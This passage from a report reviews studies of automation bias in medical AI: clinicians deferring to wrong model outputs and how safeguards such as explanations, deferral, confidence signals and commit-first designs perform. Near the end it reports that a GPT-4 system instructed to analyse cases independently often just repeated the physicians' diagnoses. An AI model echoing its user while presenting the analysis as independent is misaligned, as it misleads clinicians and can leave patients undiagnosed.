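The study shows more convincingly that the AI information mostly led readers to drop suspicions. After seeing it, they changed 168 individual judgements from suspicious to clear, and 57 of those judgements were about cancers. They changed only six from clear to suspicious, five of them correctly. The other 11 cancers gained must have been ones that a reader had flagged unaided but that were then dropped in discussion. In this study, then, the software hardly ever led a reader to suspect a cancer that she had not already suspected.

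Nearly all the suspicions that readers dropped were weak, rated 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Readers dropped them more often for subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than for specks of calcium. The average time for both readings fell from 21 seconds to 13, although part of that drop may be because readers had seen the films before.

A rough value for s follows from the totals. The software alone flagged 261 of the cancers and missed 118. If the readers recalled 95% of the flagged cancers in both sessions, they caught about half of the software's misses unaided and about 31% with its output. (Unaided readers probably recalled fewer than 95% of the flagged cancers. In that case they caught more than half of the others, and the fall was steeper.)

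### Watching where readers look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured s directly and tracked readers' eyes as they worked. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The software was real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

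The table puts this next to the other studies that allow a comparison with unaided reading.

| Study | Software | Readers | Model's misses caught unaided | Caught with its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Real | 19 unaided, 20 with output | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Sham | 5 | 97% | 67% to 79% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues (rough estimate) | Real | 3 | about 50% | about 31% |
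| Taib and colleagues | Real | 10 | 71% | 39% |

The output lowered s every time, and in the studies with real software it removed roughly 40% to 55% of the catches. The worst case in the earlier calculations, a fall to 10%, looks too pessimistic. With the figures from Taib and colleagues, and the same 90% sensitivity and 95% acceptance as before, the clinician and model together would find 894 of 1,000 ill patients, compared with 800 for the clinician alone. They would miss 32 whom the clinician would have caught without the model, which is a real loss but smaller than the gain.

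A fall of this size doesn't prove that the readers were careless, because in the earlier calculation s fell from 0.80 to 0.42 even for a clinician who used the model perfectly. But that clinician knew the model's error rates, and these readers had no way to know them. In this test set, 14 of the 20 mammograms that the software classed as negative contained cancer, so a perfectly informed reader would have become *more* suspicious after a negative result. The readers seem to have trusted the software to a degree that would suit a much better model.

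The eye tracking is of limited help in explaining why readers caught fewer cancers. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second, down from 0.47 unaided. That 6% drop seems small, given that their detections of these cancers fell by nearly half. The data are thin, but the pattern fits readers who still looked at the film and then judged it more leniently. The data don't rule out that readers looked less at the site of the cancer.

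False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in Bernstein's study. On the 14 healthy mammograms with false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they were less likely to recall these women when the software had marked something. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's trade report on the journal version of the study, gives an example that suggests why. The software put three marks on one healthy mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. They may have taken a score of 35% as reassurance, which a plain "Abnormal" label could not have given them.

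Alternatively, the readers may have recalled fewer patients in the second round regardless of what the software showed. That would explain both results and make the 32-point fall a poor measure of trust. A second group who read the cases twice without AI could have shown whether this happened.

Experience protects readers better against some AI errors than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% unaided. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. Those AI errors were false alarms, however, and the British readers, despite years of practice, still missed many of the cancers that the software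 missed. An expert may find it easier to dismiss a mark she can inspect than to keep searching a film that has none.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A radiologist can check a mark on an image in seconds, but checking a language model's fluent written diagnosis takes much of the reasoning that the doctor hoped to save. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from such a model's errors. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three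 of the six cases.

Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers. Physicians who got the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and those who got the unaltered ones averaged 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would have been about 28 points if the others were unaffected. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone saw the errors.

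The control group had correct AI advice, so the 14-point difference combines harm from the errors with any benefit from the correct advice. And since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost more points. The trial does show that a large gap remained after 20 hours of training.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied with a more basic objection, that the trial may show the effect of wrong information from any source. A confident colleague or a misprinted textbook might have misled the physicians just as badly, and the trial did not test this. An earlier experiment described by Sánchez gives their argument some support. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

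The objection seems right about the name "automation bias", but it is less damaging to the practical worry. A patient whose doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from a model is no better off if the doctor would also have accepted it from a colleague. A model also gives advice far more often than any colleague could, and it may repeat the same mistake for every patient with a similar record. But if doctors defer to advice from any source, telling them to distrust machines addresses only part of the problem.

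### A label that survives the evidence

Physicians in these experiments usually had to spot the error in a single case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians many cases and told them each outcome, which should have made a faulty model easier to recognise. They ran two online experiments with an invented disease and drug, and analysed responses from 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

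In the cases given to 105 of the physicians, the drug worked. In both groups of patients, 70% recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the bus driver's situation, because a wrong label led doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped.

At those rates, a physician would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 among the 30 with the other label. The label appears to predict recovery because the physician acted on it, as the radiotherapy forecast did in the earlier example. To find the mistake, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group and notice that 70% recovered in both.

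Most didn't. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 70 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The second rating was almost exactly right, even though they undertreated that group. One possible reason is that they had a fair comparison there, with about 17 patients treated and 13 not. They left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug.

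The other 118 physicians had a drug that did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. They gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. They were wrong about both the label and the drug, but the AI did not necessarily cause the mistake about the drug, because people tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

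Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been sensible. The participants knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history and had no warning that the classification was experimental. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers argue that physicians could reasonably follow the label at first, but that their final ratings should have reflected the evidence from 60 patients. That is fair, but no group received labels from a human expert, so the objection from Zwaan and colleagues applies here too. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

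### Trusting models too little

The harm counted so far comes from following a wrong model. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues argue that ignoring a model's good advice (underreliance) does more harm than following its bad advice (overreliance), and Küper and colleagues (2025) report that the dermatologists they studied relied little on AI. An experiment that plants errors in every third case is poorly suited to testing these claims, because it creates many more chances for overreliance and leaves far fewer for underreliance.

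One experiment gives their argument some support, although its main result seems to suggest the opposite. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 written cases, each with a recommendation from an AI model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, so overreliance looks three times as common as underreliance.

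But a useful model is right much more often than that. If clinicians kept the same habits with a model that is right 90% of the time, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would accept 50 of the 100 wrong ones and reject about 148 of the 900 right ones. At these rates, once the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time, clinicians would reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

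Sánchez describes a trial of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, that seems to fit this. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and their median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would apparently have done far better if they had copied its answers. The researchers suggested several reasons why they didn't, such as wording their questions to the model poorly or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted a first impression, but tested none of them.

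Underreliance leaves ill patients without care when clinicians reject correct alerts. Rejecting a correct "clear" leads to an unnecessary test but seldom leaves a patient untreated. In the earlier table with s at 0.60, clinicians dismissed correct alerts for 45 of the 85 missed patients, and both the model and the clinician missed the other 40. Underreliance can therefore be the larger source of missed care, particularly when the model is good and staff are tired of its alerts.

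It remains unclear whether this is usually the larger source. The calculation above assumes that people reject good advice from a 90% accurate model as often as from one that is wrong more than half the time, which seems unlikely. Choudhury's participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and lost points for each bad decision, so they had good reason to doubt it. They trusted it about three-quarters of a point less on a seven-point scale when its recommendation was wrong, but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The study also had no group working without the AI, and some clinicians may have accepted a wrong diagnosis that they would have reached on their own.

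### From the test set to the clinic

The high rate of disease in these studies probably exaggerates how many detections clinicians lose by trusting a wrong model. Readers of the Stockholm mammograms found 61% of the cancers in ordinary screening and 81% in the laboratory before seeing any AI output. They made some of the detections they later gave up only because half the women in the laboratory set had cancer. A radiologist who expects cancer in fewer than one in a hundred women finds a smaller share of cancers without AI, and so has fewer detections to lose.

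The high rate of errors may have the opposite effect. A participant who often sees bad advice has more chance to become wary than a clinician whose model rarely errs, so the experiments may understate how much people come to trust a good model. Nobody can tell from these studies alone which distortion is larger.

These experiments also provide little evidence about a model's overall effect, because researchers chose cases that the model got wrong. In July 2025, the Radiological Society of North America announced another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support (RSNA, 2025). This doesn't contradict the 32-point fall that Taib and colleagues found, because their figure covers only cancers that the software missed. A model can reduce readers' accuracy on those cancers and still improve it on other cases.

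The radiologists in Bernstein's study knew that their answers could not harm a patient or be used in a lawsuit. They often took part on days set aside for research or administration, so they were probably less tired than during a shift. With real stakes, a radiologist might check more carefully, but she might also be reluctant to contradict an AI result that will stay in the file.

The samples are small and participants' exposure to the AI is short. The Stockholm result comes from three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper. Bernstein's sessions took place over months, but participants believed that each one used a different AI program, so they could not build up trust in any of them. This evidence therefore captures almost none of the slow change that Wang and Baiocchi call habituation.

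These experiments show fairly consistently that a wrong "clear" from the AI changes clinicians' minds, but they don't measure whether patients go without treatment as a result. A miss in a reader study is a wrong answer on a form. In a screening programme, a woman whose cancer was missed might find a lump and come back, or another reader who hadn't seen the AI's output might recall her. The cancer might also grow unnoticed for two years.

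## Experiments that test safeguards

When a model wrongly classifies a patient as clear, clinicians often drop suspicions they would otherwise have acted on. A safeguard should raise the probability that a clinician catches an ill patient whom the model missed (s in the earlier formula) without lowering the probability that she accepts a correct alert (c).

Even a small drop in c can outweigh a safeguard's benefit. With a model that finds 90% of ill patients, a safeguard that undid the whole loss Taib and colleagues measured would save 32 of every 1,000 ill patients. But if it also made the clinician accept 91% of correct alerts instead of 95%, she would lose 36, and the hospital would do better without the safeguard.

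Most of the trials report overall accuracy rather than s and c separately. Overall accuracy can rise because clinicians catch more disease or because they raise fewer false alarms.

### Explanations

Some systems explain their predictions. The explanation may be a heat map that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model, a set of similar past images, or a paragraph of text. Developers hope that a clinician who sees poor reasoning will reject the prediction.

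This could work well for a score based on medical records. If the bus driver's GP had seen "low risk, no weight loss recorded" instead of just "low risk", she might have thought again about the loose trousers. Scans are harder, because a heat map may have no mark near a tumour that the model missed.

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations as a safeguard in a trial that JAMA published in 2023. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases, and some of the predictions they saw came from systematically biased models, whose errors followed a pattern. According to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Suman Pal, a hospital physician who had no part in the trial, likewise said in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*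 that the explanations had not significantly reduced the loss of accuracy. The explanations may have helped slightly, but they did not help clinicians spot errors as reliably as developers had hoped.

Xu, Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in a study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people took part, from lay people to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. Lay people judged from pictures whether moles were cancerous. Physicians had the harder task of giving a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain what they saw. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes four forms of help: the model's prediction with a confidence level, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a written explanation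 from a language model.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the written explanations made lay people follow the model more closely, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was right, a written explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the bare prediction did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the bare prediction. If these are percentage points, explained advice helps lay people on average only when the model is right about more than roughly 61% of images.

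The study's models were good enough to help lay people overall, mostly by making them better at recognising harmless moles. That could spare people needless appointments. But someone with a melanoma who reads a fluent explanation of why it is harmless may never see a doctor who could correct the error. Zewe reports that lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Physicians' accuracy did not fall when the AI's advice was wrong, even when it came with a convincing explanation. Physicians improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right, which might help them decide when to ask a colleague.

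This is much better than the radiologists did in the planted-error experiments, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. A physician listing several possible conditions can add the model's wrong suggestion and still keep her own correct one, whereas a radiologist must choose between recalling a woman and sending her home.

Physicians deferred to the model more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Across the study, the people who performed worst without the model deferred to it most. This may be sensible, since a weak diagnostician gains by copying a good model, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

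Other studies have found mixed results on whether explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with unexplained ones, and the gain did not depend on experience. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when explanations were added. The 0.8-point gain from explanations could easily be due to chance.

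The format of a language model's answer may affect how well doctors use it. In a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, according to the report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors.

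Average accuracy is a weak test of a safeguard. If a model is usually right, any explanation that persuades people to follow it will raise their average accuracy, even if it also persuades them when the model is wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

### Withholding unreliable predictions

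Selective prediction works as intended only if clinicians make the same decisions when the model abstains as they would without it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in their 2025 trial. They used the records of 45 patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath that can have several causes at once. Each of 259 clinicians assessed nine patients. They rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and then chose treatments.

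All the clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction the researchers had marked as unreliable.

The researchers chose those predictions by hand, knowing the true diagnoses. They picked 28 predictions, of which 10% were correct, and left the other 107, of which 91% were correct, visible to everyone. No real system could detect its own errors this well, so the trial measured how clinicians respond to near-ideal deferral.

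| On the 28 unreliable predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, when the patient had the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Wrongly diagnosed, when the patient did not have it | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions recovered nearly all of the overall accuracy that clinicians had lost, but entirely by reducing false alarms. Clinicians missed slightly more conditions when the model deferred to them than when it showed them a prediction that was almost always wrong. For a patient with heart failure, telling the clinician that the model deferred was apparently about as harmful as wrongly telling them that the condition was unlikely.

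The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46%, which is the 18% increase in the paper's abstract, was not statistically significant. The increase in missed treatments was significant, with clinicians failing to give a needed treatment 35% more often when the model deferred than when they had no AI. This is the closest any of these trials comes to measuring patients who go without care. However, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise.

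The misses most likely rose because clinicians read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. The researchers had anticipated this and had each clinician in the deferral group confirm before starting that they understood the model was expressing no opinion on the hidden conditions, but the misses rose anyway. Clinicians can understand this rule at the start of a survey and still find it hard to apply when one condition has a high score and the one next to it has none.

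Jabbour and colleagues offer two other explanations. Clinicians may have favoured the conditions with visible predictions because those came to mind more easily. The message may also have made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytic thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. But average difficulty ratings rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, so this second effect probably explains little.

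An earlier experiment supports the idea that visible predictions distract from hidden ones. Participants looked for animals in wildlife photographs, and deferral did reduce the harm from a wrong model. They made only one decision about each photograph, so when the model deferred, no other prediction remained on the screen.

In the earlier worked example, the clinician detected 22 more of every 1,000 ill patients when she responded ideally to deferral. If her detection rate on the deferred cases fell by seven percentage points, as it did here, she would detect about ten more instead of 22.

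Deferral may still be worth having where false alarms do serious harm, or where less experienced staff use the model. Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 21 points, and withholding the predictions restored 15 of those points. For physicians, the drop was 6 points, of which withholding restored 4. The trial was too small to test these differences statistically. It also tested only one wording of the deferral message, so a hospital could try a plainer one, such as "heart failure not assessed, please check for it".

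### Confidence signals

A system can flag a doubtful output instead of hiding it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of AI-trained physicians. Seventy-two physicians, all with AI training, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

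One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, although the two trials had different participants. It is a useful gain for cues that take a moment to read. The group received both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the reminder contributed anything.

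The 7.6-point gain is also an average over cases with sound and flawed advice, and very different effects could produce it. The lights might have raised scores by about 15 points on the three flawed cases and left the others unchanged. Or they might have raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones, because physicians rejected good advice that had a poor rating. In a clinic where nine in ten recommendations are sound, the lights would raise the average score by about 1.5 points in the first situation and lower it by about 2.5 in the second.

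The lights probably worked better in the trial than they would in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, so another language model that could produce the right diagnosis could easily flag them. When a good model makes an error of its own, the case is more likely to be hard or to lack a vital fact, so other models may well make the same error. The bus driver's incomplete record could have led all three models to the same wrong answer, and the GP might have seen a green light.

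A green light, which marks a model's answer as reliable, could do more harm than no light if the answer is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clinician without lights catches 30 of every 100 patients whom the model misses. With lights, she catches 60% of the misses marked red and only 5% of those marked green. If 70 of the 100 are marked red, she catches about 44. If only 30 are, she catches about 22, fewer than she would without the lights. In this example, the lights help only if they turn red for more than about 45 of the 100 misses. A hospital considering such a system should therefore ask how often it gives a green light to the model's real errors.

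### Judging before seeing the model

Unlike deferral or traffic lights, a commit-first design doesn't have to predict which outputs are wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of the idea, with 199 online workers and no patients. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from photographs of meals and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong.

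Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away, and some of these were also shown the AI's confidence when it was low. Of three other groups, one chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, one had to click a button to see the suggestion, and one had to wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three requirements cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, intuitive decisions.

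Taken together, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately. Participants still followed wrong suggestions on some meals that they would have judged better alone, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Clinicians may not enjoy it at the end of a long shift, and they have more reason than online workers to work around a screen they dislike.

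The Nature Medicine study suggests that order matters for physicians too, since they deferred more when the model's suggestion came first. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly and found no advantage in having physicians answer first. In the trial, 70 US physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. The model could also compare its reasoning with the physicians' and point out disagreements.

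| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | – |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | about 90% | – |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, or 92 seconds longer when the researchers left out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

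This trial contained no planted errors, so it doesn't show that commit-first designs fail to protect clinicians from errors. The model alone scored well above the physicians, so physicians who relied on it heavily were likely to do well. The trial measured how much independent judgment hurts performance when the model is good, whereas the meal experiment measured how much it helps when the model is wrong. Even with a good model, physicians who answered first sometimes did worse after seeing its analysis. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

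Everett and colleagues also found an error that commit-first designs can introduce. The physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often seems not to have done so. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it analysed the same cases without seeing a physician's answers.

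A model that repeats the clinician's opinion cannot catch a diagnosis the clinician missed. If the bus driver's GP had typed "probably viral" and the model had agreed because she typed it, she would have felt surer of a wrong diagnosis than without a model. This looks simple to fix, since software can run the model on the case before giving it the clinician's view. An image model that isn't given the radiologist's reading doesn't have this problem. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, the system also failed to display its comparison of the two opinions in 10% of the cases where the physician went first.

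Clinicians who commit first may also become attached to their own answer. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) studied more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. All of them judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, which raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points. Underreliance, which the researchers call disuse, was more common than overreliance and did more damage. Participants scored well below 50% on the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance.

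Cabitza and colleagues attribute the disuse to self-anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first judgement. They did not compare this order with one in which the AI went first, so some of the disuse might have happened anyway. Still, their result agrees with Everett's. Recording a judgement first probably makes clinicians more likely to keep it, whether it is a correct suspicion or a mistaken "normal".

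A hospital could try to preserve this stubbornness only where it helps. If the clinician suspected disease and the model did not, her first judgement would stand and the patient would have the test. If the model suspected disease and she did not, she would have to look again and give a reason for dismissing the alert. This rule would protect both s and c, but it would cause more false alarms. Vara's alert after a normal reading already works partly this way, since it can add a suspicion but not remove one.

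### Colleagues as a check

Hospital clinicians seldom decide entirely alone, and a nurse or senior doctor might object to bad advice that a tired colleague would accept. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a mock intensive care unit with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended. They could then revise their own doses, and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them.

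The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each physician received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or requested a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

This is far better than the 39% of missed cancers that British mammogram readers caught with their software's output on the screen. One reason is that an extreme dose is easy to notice. Other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper. The physicians also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The simulation used a commit-first design, in which they all chose their own dose first,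 but without a comparison group it can't show how much this helped.

Seeing unsafe advice from the AI raised the share of cases in which physicians wanted a second opinion from 40% to 57%. Junior physicians asked for one more often than senior physicians (70% compared with 28%), which made up for their slightly lower rate of stopping unsafe advice. The simulation did not include the senior doctor who would have given the second opinion, so the 92% holds only if that doctor would have been right. A wrong "clear" may not prompt the same request, because a normal result gives a junior doctor no obvious reason to call anyone.

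Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 physicians. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but they spent no more time on its explanations and did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised the doses as wrong by comparing them with what they already knew. Such a comparison would not have saved the bus driver, because the GP needed to gather a new fact.

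In one of the simulation's two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI's recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way and accepted advice they had meant to stop. Two people are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a colleague can add to the pressure to follow a model instead of acting as a safeguard.

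Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses working with an AI system in simulations. In the higher-performing teams, but not the others, members who drew more information from the AI also voiced concerns and proposed new hypotheses more often. The researchers did not assign teams to use the AI more or less, so good teams may simply be better at both using the AI and speaking up. Neither simulation tested what happens when a colleague objects to unsafe AI advice.

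*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which people could ask for a peer's opinion on an AI model's recommendation. Overreliance fell and underreliance did not rise, but only when people chose when to ask and the peers agreed with the model fairly often. The researchers suspect people asked more often when the model was wrong, so most of the extra opinions went where they could help. Peers who often disagree with a good model will sometimes talk people out of correct advice.

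Working with AI may also make colleagues less likely to speak up. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* reports that people in teams with an AI member tend to communicate in brief exchanges about the task, without the fuller discussion that makes human teams effective. A nurse who notices something odd about a patient may then have fewer chances to mention it.

### The safeguards compared

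Commit-first designs seem the most likely of the safeguards to reduce missed cases, because clinicians record any suspicion before they see the model's output. They are also the most likely to make clinicians ignore a correct alert.

| Safeguard | Effect on misses | Effect on use of correct advice | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | No reliable reduction; written explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive | Lay people follow it more; little clear change for physicians | Time to read them | Moderate: several experiments, with mixed results |
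| Withholding unreliable predictions | No fewer than when wrong predictions are shown; more missed treatments than with no AI | Clinicians lose any correct predictions that the system hides | An unaided decision on each withheld prediction | Moderate: one randomised trial of 259 clinicians, with near-ideal deferral |
| Confidence signals | Probably fewer if the signal detects the model's real errors; possibly more if it endorses them | Unclear; a poor rating could make clinicians reject sound advice | A few seconds | Weak: one trial of 72 physicians, with planted errors and a combined score |
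| Commit-first design | Probably fewer, because clinicians defer less | May fall, because clinicians stick to their first answer | About 60 to 90 seconds per written case | Moderate for reduced deference; weak for fewer missed diagnoses |
| Colleagues | Unknown; conspicuous errors prompt requests for help, but colleagues can also endorse bad advice | Probably unchanged if the clinician chooses when to ask | A colleague's time | Weak: two simulations, neither with a colleague who objected, and one experiment on peer advice |

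## Studies in breast screening and live clinics

Unlike the experiments, several large studies have followed real patients through screening programmes and clinics that use AI. Two of the products they tested have a commit-first design, at least in part.

### Double reading in Germany

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. One reader can therefore overlook a tumour without harming the patient, as long as the other sees it and the conference agrees.

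*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied Vara's software in this programme. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Three of the paper's 14 authors worked for Vara. The study was observational, and the radiologists chose between Vara's viewer and their usual software for each examination. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers filed a report from Vara's viewer. In 59% of that group, the other reader used ordinary software and didn't see the AI's output.

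Vara's viewer showed radiologists a "normal" tag in the worklist, before they read the images, for the 57% of examinations that the model classified as highly unsuspicious. For the 1.5% classified as highly suspicious, the viewer used the alert described earlier, which appears only after a radiologist has called the examination clear. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

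The software therefore showed its alert for a likely cancer only after the radiologist had recorded a reading, but it tagged likely normal scans beforehand. Eisemann and colleagues argue that delaying the alert limits automation bias. They acknowledge that the normal tag may exploit this bias, because a radiologist who sees it may be less likely to recall a healthy woman. The tag could also make the radiologist less likely to recall a woman with cancer.

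### What happened after the alerts

In the AI group, the model's score crossed the alert threshold for 3,959 women. Radiologists had already called 1,726 of these examinations suspicious, so the viewer showed no alert for them. It showed alerts for the other 2,233, and radiologists accepted 1,077. The programme recalled 541 of these 1,077 women and found cancer in 204, or 12% of all the cancers it detected in the AI group.

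Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have flagged some of them. But even if she had caught a good share, the alerts led to treatment for many women whose cancer a radiologist had just dismissed. The alerts interrupted radiologists for fewer than one woman in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher proportion of useful alerts than the sepsis score described earlier produced.

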